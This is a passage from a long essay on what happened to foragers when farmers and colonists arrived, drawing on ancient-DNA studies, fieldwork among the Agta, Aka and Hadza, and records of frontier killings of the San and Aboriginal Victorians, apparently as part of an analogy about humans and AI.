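Farmers in much of Europe had little forager ancestry at first, but the share grew over time. Lipson, Szécsényi-Nagy and colleagues examined 180 people from Hungary, Germany and Spain who lived between about 8,000 and 4,200 years ago (*Parallel palaeogenomic transects reveal complex genetic history of early European farmers*, 2017). The first farmers in Germany had 4 to 5% forager ancestry, and later groups there had around 17%. In Spain the share rose to about 23% and then 27%. It rose more slowly in Hungary, where most of the earliest farmers had no more forager ancestry than farmers in Anatolia did.

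This ancestry came from foragers who lived fairly nearby. The forager DNA in Spanish farmers most resembles that of a forager from Spain, while the forager DNA in German farmers most resembles that of one from Luxembourg. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports a similar change to local forager ancestry during the Neolithic in Portugal and Spain. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025), a University of Geneva study that combined simulations with the DNA of 67 prehistoric people, also found that mixing increased after the first farmers had passed through central Europe.

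The forager share of ancestry could keep rising only if people with a lot of forager ancestry were still around to contribute it, so foragers, or communities largely descended from them, must have lived near farming villages for centuries after the first fields appeared. A few lived among the earliest farmers. In *Genome flux and stasis in a five millennium transect of European prehistory*, Gamba, Jones and colleagues (2014) identified a person of forager ancestry in one of Hungary's oldest farming settlements. Lipson and colleagues found another at the same site, whose ancestry was about 80% forager and 20% farmer.

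Even so, very few foragers seem to have become farmers. LaPolice and colleagues simulated people moving, mating, competing for food and dying on a map of Europe, and looked for the rate of conversion to farming that best matched the ancestry of 618 people from the Neolithic. The best fit was one forager converted each year for every thousand farmers at the edge of the advance. If they assumed instead that the groups only intermarried, fewer than 3% of matings could have been between a farmer and a forager. Both figures are upper limits, because each assumes that the other process did not happen. Conversion made the advance only about 0.5% faster than migration alone would have.

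In the simulation, the foragers who neither converted nor married farmers mostly lost out in the competition for food and land. The simulation has no wars or epidemics, so it can't show what happened to real foragers. "Conversion" may also sound more voluntary than it was, since LaPolice and colleagues point out that some foragers may have been pressured or forced into farming.

### The people in the Blätterhöhle cave

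The most hopeful evidence about relations between the two groups came from the Blätterhöhle, a narrow cave at Hagen in western Germany. In *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe*, Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues (2013) studied bones and teeth that they attributed to 29 people. Some had lived more than 10,000 years ago, long before farming. The others had lived about 6,000 to 4,900 years ago, well into the farming era, and researchers had expected them to be farmers.

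The chemistry of their bones suggested otherwise. Heavy nitrogen builds up along a food chain, so people who eat a lot of fish tend to have more of it, and sulphur can help distinguish freshwater food from food raised on land. One set of the later bones came from people who ate meat or milk from grazing animals, presumably livestock, and another from people who lived largely on freshwater fish. All the fish-eaters had mitochondrial DNA typical of European foragers, while the livestock-eaters had a mixture of forager and farmer types.

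Bollongino and colleagues concluded that foragers and farmers had lived as neighbours, buried their dead in the same cave and kept to their own ways of life. The two thousand years in the paper's title run from the arrival of farming in central Europe, about 7,500 years ago, to the time of these burials. The burials therefore don't show that the same two communities were in contact for two thousand years. The foragers' ancestors could have spent most of that time far from any farmer.

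Four years later, Lipson and colleagues sequenced much more of the DNA from 17 of the later bones. The bones came from only four people, though the original study had counted most of them as separate individuals. Three of the four had eaten a farmer's diet and had 40 to 50% forager ancestry. The fourth, the only fish-eater, had about 27% farmer ancestry, which the earlier study could not have detected because mitochondrial DNA traces only the mother's line. The two groups had been mixing for some time, mostly around 6,000 years ago.

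So the case that unmixed foragers and unmixed farmers formed separate societies at the Blätterhöhle is much weaker than it was in 2013. There is better evidence that people with a great deal of forager ancestry were alive in Germany two thousand years after farming arrived, and that at least one of them still lived mainly by fishing.

Burial in the same cave is compatible with peace between the farmers and foragers but doesn't prove it. The two groups could have traded and intermarried, or they could have detested each other and used the cave at different times. Bollongino and colleagues mention both friendly and hostile contact as possibilities. In a newspaper report reposted by the Aegeus Society, Bollongino said that no one knows whether the farmers, the foragers or both wanted to keep apart.

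The much older foragers in the cave had lived on land animals, and the bones can't show why their successors turned to fish. Farmers may have taken the hunting grounds, in which case the two groups might have coexisted peacefully on terms that suited only the farmers. But the later foragers may just as well have liked fish or lived beside a good river.

### Where forager ancestry lasted

The Blätterhöhle people now look less like an isolated remnant. In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) studied 112 people from the wetlands, rivers and coasts of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, and found kinship connections across the area. One person from the cave also had a relative in northern France.

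In this region the population kept roughly 40 to 50% forager ancestry until about 4,500 years ago, about three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. Farmers had settled on the fertile soil to the south about 7,500 years ago. The wetland people took up some farming but kept hunting, fishing and gathering. The University of Huddersfield's *New research into ancient DNA sheds light on key phase* attributes this to the area's rich natural resources, which let people adopt the parts of farming they wanted. The low, wet ground was also poorly suited to the early farmers' methods, so they had less reason to take it.

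Most of the farmer ancestry came in through women. Among 43 early and middle Neolithic men, Olalde and colleagues found only Y chromosome types already common among European foragers, yet 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. Women from farming families seem to have joined communities whose men descended from foragers, and they may have brought knowledge of crops and animals with them. The DNA can't show whether they came as willing brides or as captives. These communities are the best case in western Europe of foragers meeting farmers and remaining a people with their own land and customs.

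About 4,500 years ago, people with steppe ancestry arrived in large numbers and replaced 82 to 87% of the wetland population's ancestry.

Farther east, farming brought far less genetic change. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* describes a boundary from the Black Sea to the Baltic, west of which farmers replaced foragers on a large scale. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow in Stone Age Central and Eastern Europe* (2023), a study of 56 people, reports genetic continuity in the population of Ukraine's lower Dnipro valley for 4,000 years, through the Neolithic.

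### Beyond Europe

The foragers of central Anatolia largely became farmers. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* (Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues, 2019) compared early farmers there with a forager who lived in the region about 15,000 years ago, and found that 80 to 90% of the farmers' ancestry was local. Farming also spread within southwestern Asia without large-scale genetic replacement. So the farmers who later replaced Europe's foragers were descended from foragers who had adopted farming.

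The Jōmon had foraged in Japan for more than ten thousand years when migrants from the Korean peninsula brought rice farming, about 3,000 years ago. Some skeletons from the early farming period in the southwest have more than half Jōmon ancestry, which suggests that the two groups mixed considerably at first. Most Japanese people today have only about 10 to 20%, partly because later migration reduced the share. The Ainu of northern Japan, whose ancestors did not take up rice farming, have far more Jōmon ancestry.

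The largest case in Africa is the Bantu expansion, which began more than 4,000 years ago. People speaking related languages spread from the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon over much of the continent's southern half. The amount of ancestry that local foragers passed on varied widely. Foragers who lived in what is now Malawi until about 2,500 years ago seem to have left almost no ancestry among the people there today. In South Africa, however, Xhosa speakers have a substantial share of ancestry from the region's earlier foragers and herders, much of it from women.

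### What a small ancestry share can mean

A forager share of 5% can arise without a catastrophe, because farming can feed far more people on the same land. LaPolice and colleagues assume about twenty times as many.

A hypothetical valley has 50 foragers. Farmers settle in the empty parts of it and multiply until they number 1,000, and then all 50 foragers marry into the villages. Nobody has died by violence, and everyone has descendants. The forager share of ancestry is 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%.

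In the next valley, 200 farmers arrive, kill 40 of the 50 foragers and take the other 10, all young women, as wives. The share is also 4.8% (10 out of 210).

An epidemic that killed most of the foragers could produce the same figure, and so could several centuries in which forager families had two surviving children while farming families had three. Y chromosomes would help tell the first two valleys apart, because the foragers' Y chromosomes vanish from the second, where only forager women survived to have children. But they couldn't distinguish an epidemic from a gradual decline.

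Even an enormous genetic change, such as the later replacement in Britain, can leave room for argument about how it happened. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, accept the scale of the change but offer two accounts of it, one of colonisation and one of slower drift. Allentoft and colleagues mention plague and violence as possible reasons for the similar change in Denmark. Nobody has comparable evidence of disease for the foragers whom the first farmers met there.

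It is just as risky to treat a large share of forager ancestry as evidence that the foragers fared well. A captive woman who bears her captor five children leaves more ancestry than a free hunter who lives to old age without children. If half the DNA in a village comes from foragers, their children survived, but the foragers themselves may have been honoured guests or slaves.

Ancestry shares therefore only partly support premise 1 of Barnett's argument. They show that forager populations dwindled or disappeared as separate peoples across most of western Europe, and that few of their descendants inherited the farmed land. They don't show how frightening or painful this was for the foragers.

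### Who was killing whom

Violence leaves more direct evidence, such as broken skulls and arrowheads stuck in bone. At Talheim in southwestern Germany, archaeologists excavated a pit containing 34 people, about half of them children. Attackers had killed them about 7,000 years ago, mostly with blows to the head. At Schöneck-Kilianstädten, near Frankfurt, a mass grave of about the same age held at least 26 people. The attackers had smashed more than half of the victims' shinbones at around the time of death, perhaps as torture. Young women were missing from the grave, perhaps because the attackers had carried them off.

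The victims at Talheim were farmers rather than foragers. The shapes of their wounds match the stone adzes that farmers used for woodworking, so the killers were probably farmers too, perhaps from a village a few days' walk away.

The killing went beyond a few episodes. In a 2023 survey of the skeletons of more than 2,000 early farmers from about 180 sites in northwestern Europe, Linda Fibiger and colleagues found weapon injuries on more than one in ten. Many of these injuries had healed, so people often survived attacks. The true rate was probably higher, since many wounds never reach bone.

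Foragers in Europe also killed each other before farmers arrived. In the Ofnet caves in Bavaria, two pits held more than thirty human skulls, most of them from women and children, and several had axe wounds. The skulls date from about a thousand years before farmers reached the area.

There is much less evidence of fighting between the two groups. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley thought that early farmers in Belgium had dug ditches and built palisades around their villages to keep out hostile foragers. Other archaeologists doubt this, since a palisade can also keep cattle in or other farmers out. No one has found a mass grave of foragers that clearly resulted from an attack by farmers.

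That absence is some evidence, though not very strong, against a continent-wide campaign of extermination. Foragers lived in small, scattered groups, and the bodies of fifteen people killed at a camp would probably have rotted where they fell. Farmers who massacred whole villages of people with the same houses and pots as their own had no obvious reason to treat strangers whose land they wanted any better. They probably killed foragers in some places, but nobody can say how much this contributed to the foragers' disappearance.

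The remains of Vittrup Man, who died in northern Denmark about 5,200 years ago, are rare evidence of one individual's life. Allentoft and colleagues found that he had forager ancestry like that of people on the Swedish island of Gotland, and that the chemistry of his teeth suggested a childhood outside Denmark. He grew up eating food from the sea and later ate as farmers did, so he had probably lived among them for years before someone beat in his skull with a wooden club and left him in a bog. He may have been a captive, a trader or an immigrant. Danish farmers also put their own people into bogs, so his ancestry may have been unrelated to his death.

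## What fieldwork shows about foragers living beside farmers today

Anthropologists can ask present-day foragers questions that nobody can ask Vittrup Man, such as what they owe the farmers next door, how many children they have lost and whether they are happy. The most useful studies are of the Agta of the northern Philippines. People in some Agta camps still live almost entirely by fishing, hunting and gathering, while those in others have settled and spend much of their time in rice fields. Comparing these camps is about as close as anyone can get to watching foragers adopt farming.

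### Life and death among foragers

Page and French report in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography* (2020) that commonly only 45 to 55% of forager children live to 15. *Human uniqueness?* (2021), which compares small-scale societies with wild chimpanzees, reports that the first year of life is on average more dangerous for a forager baby than for a chimpanzee.

Life expectancy at birth ranges from 16 to about 50 years across forager groups, with a median of about 26. Deaths in childhood lower these figures, so they don't show the age at which foragers usually die. If half the children in a band die at two and everyone else dies at sixty, life expectancy is 31, though nobody dies near that age. Foragers who reach 45 live on average about another 20 years, and it is not unusual for them to reach 65 or 70. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan concluded in 2007 that this pattern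 is typical of our species. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (2026) quotes their description of a risk of death that falls steeply through childhood, stays about level until the age of 40 and then climbs.

Some foragers also kill each other. The anthropologist Richard Lee, who began working with the !Kung San of the Kalahari in the 1960s, learned of 22 killings over about half a century. In such a small population, that was roughly 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the rate in the United States today. Victims in small-scale societies often know their killers. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* cites a review of 21 societies in which violence within the community caused 56% of violent deaths and violence between communities caused 38%.

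Small-scale farmers and herders today seem to do slightly better than foragers. In *Human uniqueness?*, the non-foraging societies have lower death rates at almost every age, although chance alone would produce a difference in life expectancy this large about 6% of the time. Taken alone, this evidence favours farming, but the foragers in such comparisons differ from the farmers in many other ways, including climate, local diseases and how their governments treat them. A comparison among the Agta avoids many of these problems because the people in it share a language, a coastline and most of their relatives.

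### What happened when Agta camps settled

About 1,000 Agta live in the municipality of Palanan, on the coast of northern Luzon, where they make up about 5% of the population. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* reports that they spend about 75% of the time they use to make a living on foraging, and the rest on farm work and wage labour. Since Spanish colonial times, missionaries and officials have urged them to settle down and farm. Some now live in wooden huts with metal roofs, in camps that may have a church or a water pump. Others still put up lean-tos and move on when they want to.

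Anthropologists tested the blood of 345 Agta from permanent and temporary camps. People in large camps who moved little were 2.8 times as likely as others to have a raised count of the white blood cells that multiply during viral infections. People in permanent camps had more intestinal worms, and mothers in those camps lost children at a rate 63% higher than mothers in temporary camps.

Settled mothers had more babies, however. *Demography of grandmothering*, a 2025 study of the Palanan Agta, gives a fertility rate of 7.7 children for settled women, who farmed more, and 6.6 for mobile women, who foraged more. These figures can't simply be combined with the 63%, because one comparison groups mothers by how much they move and the other by how permanent their camp is. But the researchers found that settling and farming both increased overall reproductive success, and settled mothers ended up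 with more surviving children despite the extra deaths.

Many researchers suspect that this pattern lay behind the growth of early farming populations, and the Agta are the first foragers in whom anyone has measured it. In evolutionary terms the settled mothers did well, but a mother might still prefer to have six births and lose fewer children.

*Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures* (Page, 2024) found strong evidence that individual women who farm have more children, although this pattern was missing in some populations. Societies that researchers label as farmers did not have higher fertility than those they label as foragers.

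Researchers later surveyed 415 Agta in 12 camps to find out why settled people were sicker even though they lived closer to doctors. Settled people got more treatment, and Agta near the market town were more likely to have been vaccinated. But settled people's odds of reporting a gut infection in the previous two weeks were more than three times those of people who moved around. People in camps with a water pump had about five times the odds of people who drank from mountain streams.

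The pumps themselves probably didn't make anyone ill. They stood in the large, permanent camps, where infections spread easily, and many had broken down. Some Agta also avoided them because they thought pump water was boring and stream water tasted alive. People in mobile camps leave when the camp becomes filthy, and also after a death, to escape the dead relative's spirit. A family with a metal roof and a church nearby has more reason to stay in a dirty camp.

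Hardship may lead people to settle, rather than the other way round. A family with a sick child might move closer to the hospital, and hunters who can no longer find game might move closer to paid work. Headland (1986), in *Why foragers do not become farmers*, described this kind of pressure on the Agta of Casiguran, farther down the same coast. Outsiders had moved in, game had become scarce, and the Agta could no longer live by hunting. A study that compares camps at one time can't rule out that something similar explains part of the difference in Palanan. Earlier hardship is less likely to explain the worms, since people who live for years on the same fouled ground would pick up more worms whatever their reason for moving there.

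The Agta study provides fairly strong evidence that settling in crowded camps with poor sanitation harms health, but weaker evidence that planting crops does. Çatalhöyük, with its animal pens and rubbish heaps, had similar sanitation problems. People who grew some barley but kept moving may have avoided most of these problems.

### Who lost their free time

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers the "original affluent society". He argued that they needed to work only two to four hours a day because they wanted little. Critics replied that many wild foods take a long time to prepare, and that some foragers go hungry for part of the year. When Lee added toolmaking and housework to the !Kung's hours of hunting and gathering, their working week came to about 40 hours.

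Dyble, Thorley and colleagues tested the idea on the Agta in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019). Four times a day during daylight, they noted what everyone in a camp was doing and asked about anyone who was away. In ten camps, they collected 10,706 observations of 359 people, 142 of them adults. They sorted activities into childcare, chores, leisure and work outside the camp. In some camps all the outside work was foraging, while in others up to 80% of it was something else, mostly farm labour.

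Adults spent about 35% of daylight at leisure, and men and women differed little. But people in camps that did more farm work had less leisure. Based on the trend Dyble and colleagues found, women in a camp with 80% non-foraging work would have about 22 percentage points less leisure than women in a camp that only foraged. That is more than two and a half hours a day, assuming twelve hours of daylight. For men, the drop was about 7 points, small enough to be due to chance.

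Dyble and colleagues suggest several reasons why women lost more rest than men. Fishing and hunting well takes years of practice, but almost anyone can plant rice, so farm work may have drawn in women who had mostly stayed in camp. Men may also have had no rest left to lose, since they already worked outside the camp more than twice as much as women did. Daughters seem to be affected too, as Page (2022), in *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks*, found that girls had more work in settled camps.

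The study covers only ten camps, observed from March to August, when the weather is mostly dry and the rivers are good for fishing. Other peoples don't show the same difference between the sexes. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* compares many societies and finds that men's working week rises from around 45 hours to 55 as they move fully into commercial labour, while women's stays close to 55 throughout. Both studies suggest that work increases for one sex, but they differ on which.

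The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) reports that Agta who "convert to farming" work about ten more hours a week. That phrase is a little misleading, because few Agta own rice fields. They plant and harvest on their neighbours' land, sometimes for a share of the crop. A prehistoric forager who took up farming and cleared her own plot would have kept the harvest, so she may have gained more from farming than they do. But her harvest would have been smaller, since rice in flooded fields yields much more than early crops did.

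### Trade, patrons and contempt

Agta who don't work in the fields also depend on farmers. In the four camps with records, people sold or traded about 28% of the food they foraged by weight, and about half of the fish and meat. They usually got about 1.4 kg of rice for a kilogram of meat and 1 kg for a kilogram of fish. Rice contains much more energy than either, and Dyble and colleagues estimate that a family gets two and a half times as many calories as it gives up when it trades meat, and three and a half times as many when it trades fish, not counting the walk to the village.

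Trade of this kind exists in many parts of the world, and it benefits foragers. Farmers have plenty of starch but often too little protein, while foragers often have the opposite problem. Page and French add that grain improves women's nutrition and so makes pregnancy more likely. The Agta who still forage may therefore owe some of their leisure to farming, since without their neighbours' rice they would have to spend more time digging up roots.

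The Agta get fair prices for their fish, but their neighbours commonly regard them as dirty and lazy. Agta patients have told researchers that hospital staff ignore them or treat them like children. One nurse said the Agta were not people while explaining that staff had to treat them well. At a workshop in 2014, officials blamed the Agta's poor health on their lack of permanent addresses, although Agta with permanent addresses were sicker than those without.

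In the forests of Central Africa, foragers and farmers have a closer and often harsher relationship. Aka foragers and Ngandu farmers, for example, live in the same forest in the Central African Republic. *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play*, a study of their children, describes Aka camps of about fifteen related families who hunt with nets, spears and crossbows and share their food.

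In much of the region, forager and farming families inherit ties to each other from their parents. The foragers bring meat and honey and help to clear and weed the fields, and in exchange they get cassava, plantains, iron and salt. A good farming patron may also help with a wedding or pay a fine. But he may speak of the foragers as his own and expect them to sell their meat to nobody else. Some patrons hand out clothes, tobacco or drink in advance and demand labour as repayment. The patron usually decides how much work the debt is worth, so a man can weed another family's fields for a season without reducing what he owes.

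The anthropologist James Woodburn argued in 1997 that farmers and herders across much of sub-Saharan Africa discriminate against foragers by stereotyping them, denying them rights and segregating them. Some villagers won't eat from the same dishes as foragers. Farming men may marry forager women, but forager men rarely marry farming women. Woodburn thought this contempt was largely local in origin and that colonial rule had not created it. If he was right, farmers can look down on foragers without colonial rule, and the villagers whom Europe's last foragers met may have done so too.

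Anthropologists disagree about whether these ties are partnership or exploitation. In a 1994 review of research on foragers and farmers, Katherine Spielmann and James Eder described some exchanges that benefited both sides and some foragers who had become dependent on farmers. How well foragers are treated depends largely on whether they can leave. A patron has to pay his hunters decently if they can move to another village or live in the forest for a few months. He no longer has to once loggers have cut down the forest or every village has the same arrangement.

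The Aka and the Ngandu are not at war, so Barnett's prediction that humans and AIs will coexist peacefully could come true in a world like theirs.

### Foragers who kept their independence

Some foragers have kept the ability to leave the farmers they live beside. Colin Turnbull, who lived with the Mbuti of the Congo's Ituri forest in the 1950s, described people who played the obedient servant in the villages, ate the villagers' plantains and then disappeared into a forest that the villagers feared. The villagers thought they owned the Mbuti, who thought they were making fools of the villagers. Turnbull plainly preferred the Mbuti, and later anthropologists found him too romantic. The neighbouring Efe, for example, got more than half their calories from farmers' crops. People who depend that heavily on farmers can leave for a while, but they probably can't leave permanently.

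The Raute of Nepal have been stricter, refusing to farm or settle. They carve wooden bowls and trade them for grain. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* (2024) estimates their life expectancy at birth at 27.6 years for women and 21.1 for men, well below that of groups who herd or garden. As its title suggests, drinking is now one of the concerns about their future.

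The Hadza of northern Tanzania, about 1,200 people, live among Datoga herders and Iraqw farmers. They have had such neighbours for decades at least, perhaps centuries, and some still live by hunting and gathering and move camp every few months. They have seen other ways of life up close, and many have turned them down. This is some evidence that foraging has attractions that life expectancy doesn't measure, although a Hadza who wanted to farm would need land, seed and neighbours willing to let him try.

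### How happy foragers say they are

Well-being surveys seem to be a direct way to find out how good a forager's life is. In *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues asked 145 Hadza in nine camps and 156 people in a provincial Polish town four questions about happiness. The Hadza scored much higher, averaging 5.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. Older Poles were less happy than younger ones, while age made no difference among the Hadza. An earlier round, which asked different participants a single simple question, also found the Hadza happier.

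The gap between the groups is large, but it reflects the Poles' low scores as much as anything about foraging. Surveys with the same questions gave averages of 5.62 in the United States and 5.68 in Mexico, not far below the Hadza average. Two of the four questions also worked somewhat differently in the two groups, so Frackowiak and colleagues adjusted for this before comparing them. They recruited participants through acquaintances of earlier participants, a method that may miss lonely people.

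The Poles are also the wrong comparison for the rise of farming, because they live in a provincial town in the European Union, not a Neolithic farming community. Frackowiak and colleagues themselves suggest comparing the Hadza with the Datoga and Iraqw, which would be far more informative.

Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents for *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024). Most had very little money, yet their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. At several sites the average was above 8, a level usually found only in rich countries. Part of the contrast comes from the wording of the question. The best-known world poll asks people to place their lives on a ladder, which gets lower answers, by about one point in the countries where researchers could compare recent results.

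The survey covers few people who live mainly by foraging, and most of its sites are farming, herding or fishing communities. Farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala had the highest average satisfaction, 8.6, and farmers in Zimbabwe had the lowest, 5.1, so growing crops evidently doesn't determine how satisfied people are. The village someone lived in also explained much more of the variation than how much their household owned, which suggests that local conditions such as trust, safety or family ties matter a good deal.

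Other surveys found less happiness. *Happy just because* (2021) found that people in three Indigenous societies, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo, were only slightly more satisfied than neutral. When people gave reasons, they often mentioned health and social life, but those who were content frequently gave no detailed reason. According to the study, people also express happiness differently in different cultures, so a questionnaire may impose a foreign idea of it.

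These surveys are decent evidence that people without money or modern goods need not be miserable. Foragers who met the first farmers were not necessarily hoping for a better life. But the surveys can't measure how good a whole way of life is, because only the living answer them. If half of a people's children die before 15, the adults who report being happy come from the half who survived. Some of them have buried several children and are still happy, which is evidence of human resilience but doesn't make up for those deaths.

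### How far living foragers resemble prehistoric ones

Anthropologists have long warned against treating living foragers as survivors from the Stone Age. One objection is that farmers took the best land, leaving today's foragers in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic. If so, prehistoric foragers on the fertile plains of the Danube would have lived better than the Hadza do, and would have had more to lose when farmers arrived.

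In 2007, Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe found that foragers' land supported nearly as much plant growth as farmers' land did, which weakens the objection that today's foragers have been left with poor land. Plant growth is an imperfect measure, though, because people can't eat most of a rainforest. In the 1980s some anthropologists doubted that anyone could live in such forests without crops from farmers. Hirokazu Yasuoka later accompanied a large group of Baka who lived in the forest for more than two months, mainly on wild yams and game, so at least some rainforests can feed people who don't trade.

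Another problem is that forager populations often contain only 800 to 1,000 people, so a few unlucky years can change the recorded death rate a good deal. Visitors may also miss people. Early in their work with the Agta, researchers noticed that some camps had hardly any teenagers. The young people were often away in distant camps looking for someone to marry, but their absence could have been mistaken for a sign that many children had died.

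Page and French also point out that recent forager populations grew by about 1% a year on average, which can't have been normal in prehistory. At that rate, a group of 1,000 would become about 21 million in a thousand years. Many of these populations were recovering from crashes that colonists had caused, so their birth and death rates partly result from contact with outsiders. There was also no typical forager before contact. Average family size in the recorded groups varies from 2.6 to 8.5 children. The lowest figure comes from the Efe, among whom 28% of women were unable to have children, possibly because of sexually transmitted infections.

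The longest argument about contact concerns the San. Lee's !Kung became the best-known foragers in the world, and many readers assumed that all humans had once lived like them. In *Land Filled with Flies* (1989), the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen argued that this was a mistake. He pointed out that herders had lived in the northern Kalahari for more than a thousand years, and that the San supplied ivory and ostrich feathers to traders in the nineteenth century. In his view, many San were poor because more powerful neighbours had taken their cattle and their place in this trade, and they foraged because they had no other livelihood. He thought anthropologists had failed to see that they were a rural underclass and had wrongly treated them as an ancient people.

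Lee and Jacqueline Solway replied in 1990 that contact is not the same as domination. Some San had become servants at cattle posts, but others had traded with herders for generations while still running their own lives. Archaeologists have found cattle bones and pottery in several parts of the northern Kalahari, but much less around Dobe, where Lee worked. The two sides still disagree about particular places, but few anthropologists now believe that the San were ever completely isolated or that all of them were an underclass.

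If Wilmsen was right, the San are poor evidence of what life was like before farming, and Sahlins's happy picture of foraging, which relies partly on Lee's figures, loses some of its support. But they would be better evidence of what can happen to foragers after farmers arrive, because they would show that a people can lose its herds and trade, survive for centuries on the margins of another people's economy, and then seem to a visitor to have never wanted any other way of life.

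Even that evidence makes farmers look less harmful to foragers than they were, because anthropologists can visit only surviving groups, such as the Agta, the Aka and the Hadza, whose neighbours let them live.

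## What historical records show about foragers who lost their land

From the seventeenth century onwards, some of the people who took foragers' land kept records. They reported to governors how many people they had killed, asked for more ammunition and sometimes counted the survivors. The killers and their governments wrote most of these records, which leave a great deal out. But historians can use them to follow displacements year by year, including those of peoples no anthropologist had the chance to visit.

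### The San of the Cape

When the Dutch East India Company founded Cape Town in 1652, about 30,000 San foragers probably lived in what became the Cape Colony, the historian Mohamed Adhikari estimates in *A total extinction confidently hoped for* (2010). The San lived in bands of ten to thirty people. Herders and crop farmers from farther north had already pushed most of them into the drier, more rugged parts of the country.

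From about 1700, Dutch-speaking stock farmers called trekboers moved into the interior. They were never numerous, with perhaps 1,000 independent stockholders by 1795, but they settled beside the springs, and in such dry country a family that held the only spring also controlled all the grazing around it. The trekboers' cattle fouled the water and trampled the plants that the San ate, and the trekboers shot the game for sport and for dried meat to sell in Cape Town. Hungry San raided the herds, and the farmers pursued them on horseback.

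The San raided to drive farmers out as well as to get food. They often killed whole herds and told the farmers to leave. In 1777 a commander reported that a San leader named Koerikei, who had lived among trekboers and learned Dutch, had shouted at the commander's men from a cliff, "What are you doing in my territory?" Koerikei complained that the farmers had occupied all the places where the game lived. By then, San groups of several hundred were gathering on the frontier, and they halted its advance for most of three decades.

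The farmers responded with commandos, mounted militias that the company supplied with powder and shot. The men looked for the fires of a San camp, surrounded it at night and attacked at dawn. They killed nearly all the men and many of the women, and took other women and most of the surviving children home as forced labourers. The largest expedition, in 1774, killed 503 San and captured 239, while the attackers lost one settler. The next year, another commando shot several hippopotamuses and left them on a riverbank as if they were a gift. San from the surrounding area gathered to eat them, and the commando came back before dawn and killed 122 people.

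In 1777 the colonial government authorised commandos to kill San wherever they met them. Adhikari thinks the order changed little, because commandos were already doing so. He conservatively estimates that commandos killed 300 to 400 San a year between about 1770 and 1798, or roughly 8,000 to 11,000 in total. The records of one frontier district alone show about 2,500 killed in the last decade of Dutch rule, but those records are very incomplete. They omit unofficial raids and people who died of thirst in the next drought because they had lost their springs. Nobody knows how many San were alive in 1770, so the proportion who died is also unknown.

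The British, who first took the Cape Colony in 1795, regarded the San as the real victims and tried to make peace. Adhikari's *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (2010) describes how they encouraged farmers to give the San sheep and goats, supported missions, and closed Bushmanland, a dry northern region, to settlers. Recorded killings by official commandos fell from about 2,500 in the last decade of Dutch rule to 367 in the next decade.

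The San lost their country anyway. Most of them ate the sheep they had been given, because they were hungry and their customs obliged them to share. Nobody policed Bushmanland's boundary, which ran along imaginary lines through semi-desert, and colonists had taken about a fifth of the region by 1825. In the 1850s stock farmers discovered that merino sheep could live there, and over the following years they massacred band after band of San. Louis Anthing, a magistrate who investigated the killings, estimated in the early 1860s that no more than 500 San remained in the region. He proposed a new reserve and a local court to protect them. The government didn't want to pay for these and eventually dismissed him, after disputes that also concerned his own conduct and debts.

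Many San survived as farm servants. Colonists called them "Hottentots", the name they used for the Khoikhoi herders, and many of the servants eventually came to identify that way too. By the 2000s only about 7,500 people in South Africa identified as San, and about 6,000 of them had recently come from Namibia and Angola, though many more South Africans have San ancestors. So a geneticist could find plenty of forager ancestry in a population whose forager ancestors had lost their land, their freedom and their name.

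### The Aboriginal people of Victoria

In what is now the Australian state of Victoria, the same thing happened much faster. About 60,000 people lived there in 1770, according to McCalman and Smith's *Family and Country*. Some in the west had built eel farms and stone houses. Population figures like this are rough. *Fractional Identities* (Smith 2008) explains that estimates for the whole of Australia differ a great deal, partly because early observers may have counted people after new diseases had already reduced their numbers.

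Smallpox reached Victoria before settlers did. McCalman and Smith think an epidemic that broke out near Sydney in 1789 halved the Aboriginal population, and another around 1830 halved it again. When permanent settlement began in the mid-1830s, about 15,000 Aboriginal people were left. Within a decade, government sources put the number at 2,000. By then Victoria had 60,000 colonists and six and a half million sheep.

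On these figures, disease reduced the population by 45,000 before settlement, and in the following decade it fell by another 13,000, or 87% of those who remained. The Yoorrook Justice Commission, an Aboriginal-led official inquiry, dates the collapse later. The BBC's *Inquiry finds British committed genocide on Indigenous Australians* gives the commission's figures, which put the fall from 60,000 to 15,000 in the years after settlement began. The commission concluded in 2025 that British colonists had committed genocide in Victoria, and its *Yoorrook for Transformation* (2025) describes massacres, disease, sexual violence and the removal of children. Three of the five commissioners did not approve of including the key findings, according to the BBC, which does not say why. If McCalman and Smith have the dates right, most of the deaths came before settlement, but the first decade of settlement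 was still deadlier, in proportion, than the two smallpox epidemics together.

The University of Newcastle's *Colonial Frontier Massacres in Australia, 1788-1930* (2024) helps show how many of the 13,000 were killed by settlers. It is the most careful count of mass killings, presented as an online map with the evidence for each site. It counts an attack as a massacre if the killers meant to kill and at least six people who had little means of defending themselves died in it. The threshold is six because foragers commonly lived in groups of about twenty, so killing six would remove nearly a third of a group and leave the survivors struggling to find food or defend themselves. Where sources say that between six and ten people died, the map records six.

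The final version lists 438 sites across Australia, where attackers killed at least 10,657 people in total. An earlier version had fewer sites but a higher toll of 11,257, because the team later reduced some very large estimates that rested on weak evidence from long after the event. Those reductions are a good reason to trust the remaining figures. The project's *Statistics*, whose national totals differ slightly, show 49 massacres in Victoria, with 1,052 Aboriginal and 8 colonist victims.

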